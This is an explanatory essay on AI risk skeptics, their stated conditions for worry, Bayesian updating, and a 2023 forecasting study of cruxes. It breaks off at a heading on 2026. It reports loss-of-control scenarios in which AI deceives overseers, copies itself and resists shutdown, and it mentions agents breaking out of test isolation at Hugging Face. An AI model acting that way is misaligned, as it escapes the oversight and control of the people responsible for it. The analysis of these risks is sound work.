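# What AI risk skeptics said would worry them, and what happened when it came to pass

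## The skeptics, their claims and the charge against them

An AI risk skeptic is someone who thinks artificial intelligence (AI) poses no serious risk of catastrophe, or none that needs attention now. Several of the best-known people in the field have held this view since about 2015. Some also named feats that would change the situation, such as a car that could drive itself anywhere, a program that could work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, or a machine as clever as a cat. AI systems have since fully or partly achieved a number of such feats, and some of the skeptics are no more worried than before. Critics accuse them of moving the goalposts. The skeptics reply that the critics misunderstand what the tests were for.

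### What there is to be skeptical about

Catastrophic AI risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, or of people permanently losing control over their future. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or its prospects collapse for good. People casually call both "doom", a word that covers several scenarios. People could use AI to design a biological weapon or cripple a power grid. A system that acts on its own could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. Or AI could begin to improve AI faster than anyone could follow, the scenario that frightens people most, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

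Most of the argument concerns loss of control, the idea newcomers most easily mistake for a film plot. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained it plainly in 2016 in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the danger comes from releasing a process that pursues its objective more intelligently than the people who wrote the objective, who may be unable to predict or undo what it does. In their account, the machine needs neither consciousness nor malice. The stock illustration is the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary machine that harms people only because they are in the way of making more paperclips. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* repeats it for lay readers.

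### Why the answer was "not yet"

In the 2010s the common reply to all this was that such machines, dangerous or not, were nowhere near. Earlier forecasts had failed, so people had reason to discount new ones. Marvin Minsky, who headed MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, and Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985. American Heritage (2001) contrasted those forecasts with Minsky's 1982 admission that the problem was among the hardest in science.

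In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for worrying early about superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, answered with a survey. In March 2016 the field's main American scholarly association asked 193 of its fellows, on his behalf, when we would achieve superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5 percent chose ten to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years, and 25 percent never. Etzioni treated anything past 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

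Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni's survey had not asked about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was worried. Bostrom had asked the most cited researchers in the field about harm, and more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or catastrophic. Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's logic, nobody should have raised the alarm about climate change either. They were surely right about the survey, because an estimate of when something will arrive is not an estimate of how dangerous it will be. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* also listed established researchers who shared the concern, including David McAllester, whose work had influenced the algorithms of the chess computer Deep Blue.

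Still, Etzioni's respondents have done fairly well as forecasters. The ten-year window closed in March 2026, and even people who are now very frightened write that superintelligence has yet to be built.

A skeptic who says "not yet" rather than "never" accepts that the time to worry could come, which raises the question of how anyone would recognize it. Several skeptics answered that question in print.

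### The systems and the tests

Most of the disputed results since 2019 come from large language models. Developers build one by training a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The best-known series is OpenAI's GPT, which ran from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-6 in 2026.

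A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through long intermediate steps before it answers. It writes out its working, often notices a mistake, and tries another way. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to act over many steps. It runs code, opens web pages or sends messages, then looks at the result and decides what to do next. Many programmers now mostly supervise agents that write the code. In July 2026, agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test that should have kept them isolated.

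Researchers compare such systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Nobody can measure understanding or common sense directly, so researchers use benchmark scores as a proxy. Driving examiners similarly watch a candidate for forty minutes and infer how well they will drive for decades. That inference fails if the candidate has memorized the test route, and much of the dispute over AI is about whether the systems have done something similar.

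### The people

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team and the online-teaching company Coursera, made the skeptics' most famous remark when he compared fear of killer robots to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni published a list of warning signs after his survey.

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. Hinton and Bengio have become deeply worried about AI risk, but LeCun has not. In Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he blames the year's incidents with AI agents on "leaky" test enclosures and bad design.

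François Chollet wrote Keras, a popular programming library for neural networks. In 2017 he argued that a runaway "intelligence explosion" was implausible, and in 2019 he published ARC, a set of abstract puzzles designed to show whether a system can learn something new. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at MIT, once directed its main AI laboratory and has founded several robot companies. He publishes predictions with dates attached and scores them himself every year.

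Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for years that current neural networks are unreliable, often by showing that they get simple questions wrong. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* calls him a "critic/skeptic of AI", which is fair if it isn't taken to mean that he thinks AI is harmless. In September 2026 he wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI was already doing harm and carried many real risks, and that enabling OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading AI companies, might prove one of the worst things humanity has ever done. He also presumes that superintelligence will come eventually. He rejects the step from there to the death of everyone, which he says he has never seen anyone argue with any sophistication.

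Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates their point that a long causal chain runs from a more capable system to an effect on society. Benefits and harms arrive when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, which leaves many places to intervene along the chain.

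The skeptics hold different views, so a result that contradicts one of them may not contradict another. LeCun thinks the leaders of the big AI companies are deluded about the danger. Marcus thinks the companies are themselves a danger, and that a decade of doom talk has made them richer. LeCun says he worries about control over AI becoming concentrated, because that would shape everyone's information, in a remark carried by TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State. Kapoor expects AI to give computer attackers a temporary lead over defenders in the next few years, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*.

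### Two kinds of doubt

Capability skeptics doubt that AI systems can do, or will soon do, some demanding task. Risk skeptics doubt that AI would be catastrophically dangerous even if it were very capable.

People can doubt AI's abilities without doubting its dangers, and the reverse. Prakash Narayanan, an investor turned AI commentator (not the Narayanan of the Princeton pair), expects AI to start improving itself within a year and says it may already be smarter than any single person. Yet in Shapira, *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he puts the chance of doom by that date at "literally zero", because a market of competing AIs, each of which somebody has to pay for, will stop any one of them from taking control of the future. No benchmark score could count against that view. Marcus is close to the reverse case, with strong doubts about what the systems can do and strong fears about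 what companies will do with them.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer some evidence for separating predictions of AI's capabilities from predictions of its social effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worries a great deal about AI, wrote an essay predicting how the world would change up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his account of the technology eerily accurate and his account of its social effects wrong in direction, which they say he has conceded. This is weak evidence, since it is one essay by one forecaster.

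Skeptics who said "not yet" in the 2010s combined the two doubts. They weren't worried about the danger because they thought AI lacked the ability, so they would need a new reason not to worry once it had that ability.

### The charge, and an older one like it

Critics accuse the skeptics of declaring, each time an AI system passes a test, that the test did not matter. The charge is now common enough that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes it as a one-line joke in the table of contents of *AI #189*. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the risk of extinction seriously, makes the fullest recent version of the charge, against the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) goes through the models generation by generation. In 2019, around the time of GPT-2, Pinker already doubted that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2022,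 after Marcus found that GPT-3 could not say how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then one more, Pinker guessed that larger models would keep failing in this way. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI systems could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that improvement would be exponential. Alexander writes that GPT-4 could add two and one, and that GPT-5 could do much harder problems.

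Alexander's list is damaging because it shows a series of forecasts about capability that turned out too low. That is a good reason to trust the next forecast less, but it does not support the charge of moving the goalposts, because Alexander does not show Pinker promising to worry once a program could count trophies. Pinker's main argument for calm was instead that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, and that any system can know only what observation and experiment teach it.

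The charge resembles an older complaint, known in the field as the AI effect, that people stop calling an ability intelligence once a machine has it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described the pattern in *Machines Who Think*, and a quip credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler defines AI as "whatever hasn't been done yet". Chess is the standard example. For decades it stood for high intellect, but when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said the machine had merely searched through an enormous number of moves. Reading printed text and recognizing speech were also once central problems of AI and came to be seen as ordinary engineering. Brooks, one of the skeptics, made the same complaint in 2002, when he said that once people understand how a system works they call it just computation.

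The AI effect need not involve dishonesty. Researchers who expected chess to require general intelligence, and then saw computers master it through fast search, had learned something about chess. The AI effect is also mainly a dispute over a word, whereas the charge against the risk skeptics concerns whether to be afraid, and the danger of a system does not depend on what anyone calls it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, itself skeptical of extinction talk, points out that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, let alone self-aware.

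### The skeptics' reply

The usual defence is that the test never measured what people thought it did. A high score may reflect answers that were already in the training text, or a shortcut the test's designers overlooked. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, applies a version of this argument to everyday users, who he thinks mistake better-presented language for better reasoning. Opponents accept part of the argument. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that benchmarks do not always measure real-world usefulness and that a system may be capable of a task without being reliable at it.

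The defence that a test was a poor proxy is an empirical claim, and researchers can often check it. If a model passes a set of puzzles but fails the same puzzles with the names and numbers changed, the skeptic has a point. If it passes those too, and goes on to do useful work of the same kind, the claim is hard to sustain. The defence is much weaker when raised only after the result comes in, above all by the person who proposed the test. A revision is fair, rather than a moved goalpost, if the skeptic could have given the reason for it beforehand.

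### Where the dispute stood in autumn 2026

By then the debate had reached the general public. In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading companies of gambling with everyone's lives, and it drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Within days Marcus told the public that it need not fear that scenario, and in October LeCun repeated that he was not worried "at all". Narayanan and Kapoor republished an old essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, in AI as Normal Technology, arguing that such percentages come from no validated method. OpenAI withheld its newest model on safety grounds, and company leaders agreed at the White House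 to voluntary controls and outside audits. Bloomberg's editors welcomed the agreement and advised prudence over panic in *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, which ran in The Korea Times. On 19 November Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, or might not. Four days later Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, answered Alexander by turning to the other side's forecasts. Alexander had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI exterminates humanity, and Pinker pointed out that the year its authors had called most likely was six weeks away. The passage he quotes from it, however, dates the killing to mid-2030.

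## What counts as a stated condition, and when changing it is fair

Critics quote many of the skeptics' old remarks as if they were promises to worry. Some are, but others are predictions, comparisons or reasons for staying calm. A skeptic whose prediction fails has made a mistake but hasn't broken a promise. He can only have changed his conditions for worrying if he had stated some in the first place.

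### Five kinds of statement

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, recorded examples of all five kinds in the spring of 2023, when it ran a two-month organized debate between skeptics of AI risk and people worried about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) quotes the participants under aliases.

A stated condition has the form "if X happens, I will worry". Rosenberg and colleagues write that the skeptics in the study "would update their views based on real-world demonstrations of dangerous AI capabilities", and each skeptic gave a numerical estimate of how much. Oren Etzioni's published warning signs take the same form.

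A "not yet" statement runs "there is no X, so there is no need to worry yet". A skeptic with the alias Ash wrote: "I'm skeptical of other x-risk scenarios w/o crazy advancement in robotics." ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.)

A capability forecast is a claim that AI will never do something, or won't do it soon. For example, a skeptic called James wrote, "AGI is much harder than experts think, and will take longer." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. If it arrives early, James will have been wrong about the timing, but we can't tell from this remark how worried he would be.

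Some skeptics compare fear of AI with another fear they think foolish. The best-known example is Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars. Another skeptic, Blake, dismissed the worried side's scenarios with "See: Y2K", the computer date bug that was supposed to cause havoc on 1 January 2000. These analogies don't count as stated conditions because they set no test that a machine could pass or fail.

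Finally, two sides can agree on a forecasting question in advance, with fixed wording, a deadline and a rule for judging the answer. One of the study's questions was whether, before 2030, an AI would be able to write programs longer than 10,000 lines and reliably free of bugs. Participants estimated the chance of this and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if it happened. The median skeptic gave it a 70 percent chance and put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12 percent whether or not it happened. If an AI writes such code and these skeptics stay calm, they will not have changed their stated position.

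### Why "not yet" is not a promise

Ash treated advanced robots as necessary for most of the disasters people describe, but that doesn't make them sufficient. If robots become extremely capable, Ash loses one reason for dismissing the danger but may have others. Several skeptics in the study thought that killing every human would be very hard even for an AI that wanted to, and that people would react to early signs of trouble.

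Ash should still update, though, and simple arithmetic gives the amount. If danger is impossible without X, the chance of danger equals the chance of X multiplied by the chance of danger once X exists. Suppose someone thinks X has a one-in-ten chance of arriving this century and puts the overall danger at 0.1 percent. That implies a 1 percent chance of danger if X arrives, so when it does, he should raise his estimate tenfold. If he had thought X almost certain all along, he would hardly need to change his estimate. So the people who were most confident that X was far away should update the most when it arrives.

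Listeners tend to infer more than this. A parent who says "no pudding until you've eaten your carrots" has not strictly promised pudding afterwards, but a child who eats the carrots and gets no pudding has a fair complaint. Similarly, a scientist who tells an audience not to worry because AI can't yet do X invites them to infer that they should worry once it can. If he has other reasons for calm that X would not affect and doesn't mention them, he misleads his audience. He could easily avoid this by adding, "and even then I'd want to see Y."

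### When a skeptic may drop a condition

A skeptic who really did promise to worry if an AI system did X may still be justified in not worrying when one does.

One possibility is that the system passed without having the ability the test was supposed to detect, in which case it is fair to withdraw the condition. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer, because it was reading tiny involuntary movements in the people around it.

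AI tests can go wrong in a similar way. Researchers often publish a benchmark's questions and answers on the web, where developers collect training text, so a model may have been trained on the test itself, a problem called leakage. To check for it, researchers can write new questions of the same difficulty after the developers have finished collecting text, and compare the scores. A test can also contain a shortcut, which is a pattern that gives the answer away. If the correct option in a multiple-choice test is usually the longest, a model can do well without using the question. To check for this, researchers can show the model only the options, and if it still scores better than chance, the test is faulty.

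A skeptic who blames leakage or a shortcut has used up that excuse once later models pass a clean version of the test.

A skeptic may instead have warned beforehand that the test was only a proxy, as James did in the study. One question was whether evaluators would find, by the end of 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Nearly everyone else on the skeptical side thought a "yes" would be alarming. James wrote in 2023 that it might not be, because the answer might be "Yes, but only barely", because a system with these abilities might not hurt anyone, and because people would respond by strengthening their safeguards. Those reasons may be poor, but he gave them years before the deadline, so he can't have invented them to explain away a result.

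In either case the skeptic should name a replacement that a machine could in principle meet. "I'll worry when it passes this harder test" qualifies, but "I'll worry when it really understands" doesn't unless the skeptic explains how anyone would tell. Some people conclude from experience that no test will settle the matter, which is a respectable position, but they can't then keep citing failed tests as reasons not to worry.

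A skeptic who cited a test while machines were failing it can't fairly call it meaningless once they pass, unless something about the test has changed or he has learned something new about it. This kind of inconsistency is often the easiest to catch. A revision is also unfair if the skeptic replaces one condition with another without mentioning the first, or justifies the change with a reason that would have excused any result.

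### How far a met condition should move anyone

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a skeptic thinks there is a 1 percent chance that AI is dangerous. Researchers devise a test that AI systems are three times as likely to pass if the danger is real as if it isn't, and a system passes.

Suppose AI is dangerous in 100 of 10,000 possible worlds and safe in the other 9,900. Suppose also that a system passes in 60 percent of the dangerous worlds and 20 percent of the safe ones. The system then passes in 60 dangerous worlds and 1,980 safe ones. A skeptic who sees it pass knows he is in one of these 2,040 worlds, so his probability of danger rises from 1 percent to 60 in 2,040, or about 2.9 percent. This way of revising a probability in response to evidence is called Bayes' rule.

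His estimate has nearly tripled, so he would be wrong to say the result changed nothing. But the odds are still more than thirty to one against danger, so he has no reason to panic. When a condition is met, a person's view should change, though the change may be small.

By the same numbers, if the system had failed, he would be in one of 40 dangerous worlds or 7,920 safe ones, and the danger would be 0.5 percent. A failure lowers his estimate of the danger only because a success would have raised it, so he can't count the failures and ignore the successes.

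Small changes in his estimate also add up. Four such results would take him from 1 percent to 45 percent if each were independent evidence, but in practice they rarely are. When one new generation of models passes four tests, a single improvement may explain all four results, and together they may be worth little more than one. Honest people can disagree about how much a run of passed tests should count.

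Someone who started at 20 percent would move to 43 percent after one pass. The gap between this person and the skeptic would grow from 19 points to 40, although both gave the evidence the same weight. Accumulating evidence therefore won't necessarily bring the two camps together.

### The 2023 experiment

The Forecasting Research Institute's study is the most careful attempt so far to get both camps to say in advance what would change their minds. It grew out of a 2022 tournament in which AI specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) disagreed about extinction risk and failed to persuade one another.

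The institute recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk for the follow-up. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists, each of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent. The concerned group was made up of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Many came on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Participants argued for eight weeks on a private forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view before proposing a test of it. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

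The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction or a collapse that left humanity below a million people, or with a tiny economy, for at least a million years. A person could therefore expect AI to kill billions and still answer no. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12, and the concerned group's fell from 25 percent to 20. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how seriously governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, rather than to anything the skeptics had said.

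To find out what would move people further, the organizers and participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger question. They came up with about 250. Every two weeks the organizers picked roughly 11 of the most promising and asked everyone for quick forecasts, which took about ten minutes each. Four questions also got a full hour. In all, participants forecast 37 questions, 36 of them with deadlines around 2030.

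Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by how much a person could expect to learn from the answer. They took the change in that person's estimate of catastrophe if the event happened and the change if it didn't, and weighted each by how likely the person thought it was. In symbols, where C is the crux and U the catastrophe:

value of information = P(C) × D[P(U given C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U given not C), P(U)]

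D is a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). It treats a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent as more significant than one from 15.1 to 15.2 percent. The study gives the example of an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7 percent. The answer to this question would give her about 2 percent of the information she would get from being told whether the catastrophe will happen, which made it a good question by the study's standards.

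The table lists the leading cruxes from both camps, with two capability milestones for comparison. Before any of these events, the median skeptic put the risk at 0.10 percent and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. Each figure is a separate median.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance of it | Skeptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of it | Concerned: risk if it happens |
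|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts AI existential risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1.00% | 30% | 28% |
| Top superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 40% | 25% |
| An AI, unprompted, heavily influences a democratic election | 0.3% | 1.00% | 2% | 20% |
| Evaluators find AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.00% | 25% | 25% |
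| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 2% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 40% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.10% | 5% | 2% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 70% | 0.12% | 65% | 25% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |

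Each camp would be swayed most by people like themselves changing their minds. The skeptics would respond most if superforecasters became worried, and the concerned group if alignment researchers became less worried. The median skeptic would not change their view at all if alignment researchers changed theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took a change of mind as a sign that good evidence had appeared, but didn't expect people outside their own camp to judge that evidence well.

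Feats of AI ability barely affected the skeptics' estimates of the danger. They gave AI a higher chance than the concerned group did of solving one of the great open problems in mathematics, but said a solution would leave their estimates almost unchanged. The median skeptic also gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88 percent. The skeptics doubted that such a system would kill everyone that soon.

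This matters for the public skeptics, because most of their conditions are things an AI would have to be able to do. If they are unworried for the same reasons as the skeptics in the study, they named the wrong conditions, and their critics have been watching the wrong results. The comparison is only suggestive, since the views of 11 forecasters may not represent those of Yann LeCun or Gary Marcus.

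The best question for bringing the two camps together was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute tied the question to METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. It was the most useful question for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant.

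The question still wasn't very useful. In the pair that Rosenberg and colleagues use as typical, the skeptic Blake put the risk at 0.2 percent and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points. The expected gap after the answer was about 21.5 points, some 5 percent smaller. Most of that narrowing would come from a "no", which would lower Yael's estimate to 19.4 percent. A "yes" would raise Yael's estimate to 30.5 percent while Blake's stayed near 0.2, leaving them further apart.

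The figures are shaky, as the institute admits. With so few participants, the rankings of most of the skeptics' cruxes could be due to chance. People are also bad at predicting how they will react. Most of the concerned group thought new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several later lowered their estimates because of policy. When asked about two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first, the median concerned participant said after ten minutes' thought that they would raise the risk to 37 percent. After an hour's thought the figure was 17 percent, lower than the group's starting estimate. If people who are paid to think carefully can't settle on how an event would change their minds, a condition that someone mentions offhand in an interview deserves some leeway.

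Beliefs can also stay unchanged in disputes outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2025 paper about scholars who had run joint projects with their opponents, about 34 percent reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent that nobody's had, and 41 percent that it was complicated.

The two groups' estimates were much closer when the organizers asked about the next thousand years and included a halving of the population or widespread misery as well as extinction. The skeptics' median was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent. The skeptics spread that risk over centuries, while the concerned group expected most of it before 2100.

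### Whether any of the cruxes has come to pass

Nearly all the questions have deadlines around 2030. They can be answered "yes" before then but not "no", and events in 2026 came close to a "yes" on two of them.

One condition was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost them at least $10 million, after it showed "power-seeking" behaviour. The institute's list of such behaviour included hacking that the system did on its own. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like an example. Whether the developers' reaction counts is much less clear, because pausing a system or withholding it from release is not obviously the same as disabling it. Even a clear "yes" would have changed little, since the median skeptic expected to put the risk at 0.20 percent if this happened and 0.12 percent if it didn't.

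A break-in alone would not meet the condition in the METR question. METR or a similar group would have to conclude that the best systems had all three abilities, in real conditions or something very close to them. The wording is also ambiguous. "Avoiding shutdown" might mean that copies of a program restart one another, which is fairly easy, or that a system hides itself across computers it has broken into, which is far harder. Although this was among the best questions the two camps could agree on, they could still argue over whether a system had met the condition.

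### The verdicts

Each skeptic's case needs one verdict on the condition and another on the response.

A condition is met if AI systems have done what the author described, judged by the author's own wording, and the result has stood up to checks for leakage and shortcuts. It is partly met if they have done some of it, or done it in easier circumstances than the author specified. For example, a car might drive itself in certain cities when the author said anywhere. It is not met if they have done none of it, even in easier circumstances. It is untestable if no result could settle it, as with every pure analogy and any condition too vague to judge.

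An author's response counts as "became concerned" if they now say in public that they take the danger more seriously. "Revised with reasons" means that they changed the condition, gave a reason they could have given beforehand, and set a new condition that a machine could meet. "Revised without reasons" means that they changed the condition and offered no such reason. "No response found" isn't proof of bad faith, because the author may never have returned to an old remark. "Never promised concern" is for authors who made a forecast, an analogy or a "not yet" statement but did not say they would worry.

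Steven Pinker's doubt about counting trophies, for instance, earns "met" for the feat and "never promised concern" for the response.

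## Andrew Ng's Mars comparison and Oren Etzioni's warning signs

Five years after Andrew Ng first compared fear of AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars, Oren Etzioni endorsed the remark and named four developments that would make it outdated.

### The Mars comparison

In 2015 Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, told Splinter for *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In hundreds of years, he said, people might have colonized Mars and be dying there of pollution, and that would be a pressing issue. He said AI might also turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't see how to work productively on something so far away.

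A few months later Ng shortened the joke. In a Quora answer, which HuffPost reprinted as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he wrote of Mars, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" He repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference on 9 March 2016, the day after a Google program had beaten a champion at the board game Go. According to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016), he conceded that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about. He had no objection to committees studying the matter, but he didn't want to sit on one. He worried instead that AI would soon put people out of work.

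In the long version, Ng claims that evil AI is centuries away and that nobody can do anything about it yet. He also admits that a crowded Mars would be a real emergency that people would then have to deal with, which the one-line version leaves out.

Ng never said what in AI would correspond to landing. Taken literally, the comparison doesn't make landing the moment to worry either, since a few astronauts would not overcrowd the planet. But he did say in the Quora answer that the supply of labelled data held AI back, because nearly all its value came from supervised learning, in which people label each example for the machine. He hoped for a breakthrough in learning without labels and said nobody could predict when one would come. Large language models were that breakthrough, or something close to it, because they learn mostly from text that nobody has to label.

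He also told Splinter that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. His evidence was that translation programs had been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people. Today's models translate much better, so that obstacle has largely gone. But they still need vastly more text than a child does, and whether human-level AI needs different algorithms is in dispute. Ng hadn't said that he would worry when either obstacle disappeared.

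### Russell's replies

Stuart Russell answered the claim that the danger is too distant to worry about in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an extract from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that when to start worrying depends on how long the preparations will take as well as when the trouble will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start trying to stop it.

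He also thought the analogy was false, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are spending enormous sums on building more capable AI. He proposed a better comparison, a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells another analogy from his book, in which aliens email humanity that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office.

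None of this depended on AI being close. *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review of the book, gives Russell's estimate for superintelligent AI as about eighty years, which he called more conservative than the typical researcher's. The reviewer says Russell was asking only for a few people to look into the problem, which is not very far from Ng's committee.

The asteroid comparison is a less complete answer to the claim about usefulness. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and mass, and engineers know roughly what it would take to push it. In 2015 nobody knew how a superintelligent machine would work, and Ng could reasonably doubt that research on controlling one would turn out to be relevant. Russell replies that when you can't say how long the preparations will take, you should start early. Both points had some force, but Ng's no longer applies, because by 2026 researchers had real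 systems to study, including the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Ng himself was by then saying that there was important work to do on controlling such systems.

### Etzioni's canaries

Etzioni ended his 2016 exchange with Dafoe and Russell in MIT Technology Review by agreeing with them that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data. "Time will tell," he added. In February 2020 the magazine published his article on what data he would look for, *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*. The essay *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces the article in full and argues with it paragraph by paragraph.

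Etzioni wanted an event that would warn of human-level AI before it arrived, as canaries warned coal miners of poisonous gas by collapsing before the men did. He rejected victories at games such as Go because he credited them to the human engineers. He also rejected the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, because a machine that really passed it would already be human-level AI. He proposed four signs instead.

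One of Etzioni's warning signs was **AI that formulates its own learning problems**. A teenager who wants to drive decides to take lessons, notices that her parking is poor and practises it. Etzioni wrote that machine-learning programs do only the last step of such a process, the statistical calculation. He explained the idea more fully in October 2020 in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, an interview with John Etchemendy, the institute's co-director. People choose the problem, decide how to represent it, label the data and write the loss function, which is the formula that measures how wrong a program's answers are. He compared saying that machines learn to saying that baby penguins fish, when their parents catch the food and put it in their mouths. Etchemendy thought this was the best of the warning signs.

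**Human-level driving.** Etzioni thought people should deploy limited self-driving cars as soon as they reduced accidents, but he would count this warning sign as met only when cars drove as well as humans. He gave a person in a wheelchair crossing the street as an example of an unusual event that can make AI fail disastrously.

**AI doctors.** To count as a warning sign, an AI doctor would have to interview patients, consider complications and consult other doctors, not just read scans. It would also have to come close to human ability across many tasks and in circumstances nobody had anticipated.

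**Substantive dialogue on a rich topic.** Etzioni told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa couldn't answer. Working out what "it" refers to is a problem from a well-known type of language test, the Winograd schema. Etzioni doubted that a machine that couldn't do this was about to take over the world.

Near the end he quoted Ng on Mars and added, "Until the canaries start dying, he is entirely correct." He also wrote of what would follow when "a canary" collapsed, so one was enough. He told Stanford HAI that if the signs appeared, they would show AI to be "a lot closer than we thought", and if they didn't, the danger was decades or even centuries away. The signs therefore concern when human-level AI will arrive, not whether it will be dangerous. But because he endorsed Ng's comparison only until a sign appeared,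 he could no longer rely on it as a reason for calm once one did.

### The state of the canaries in 2026

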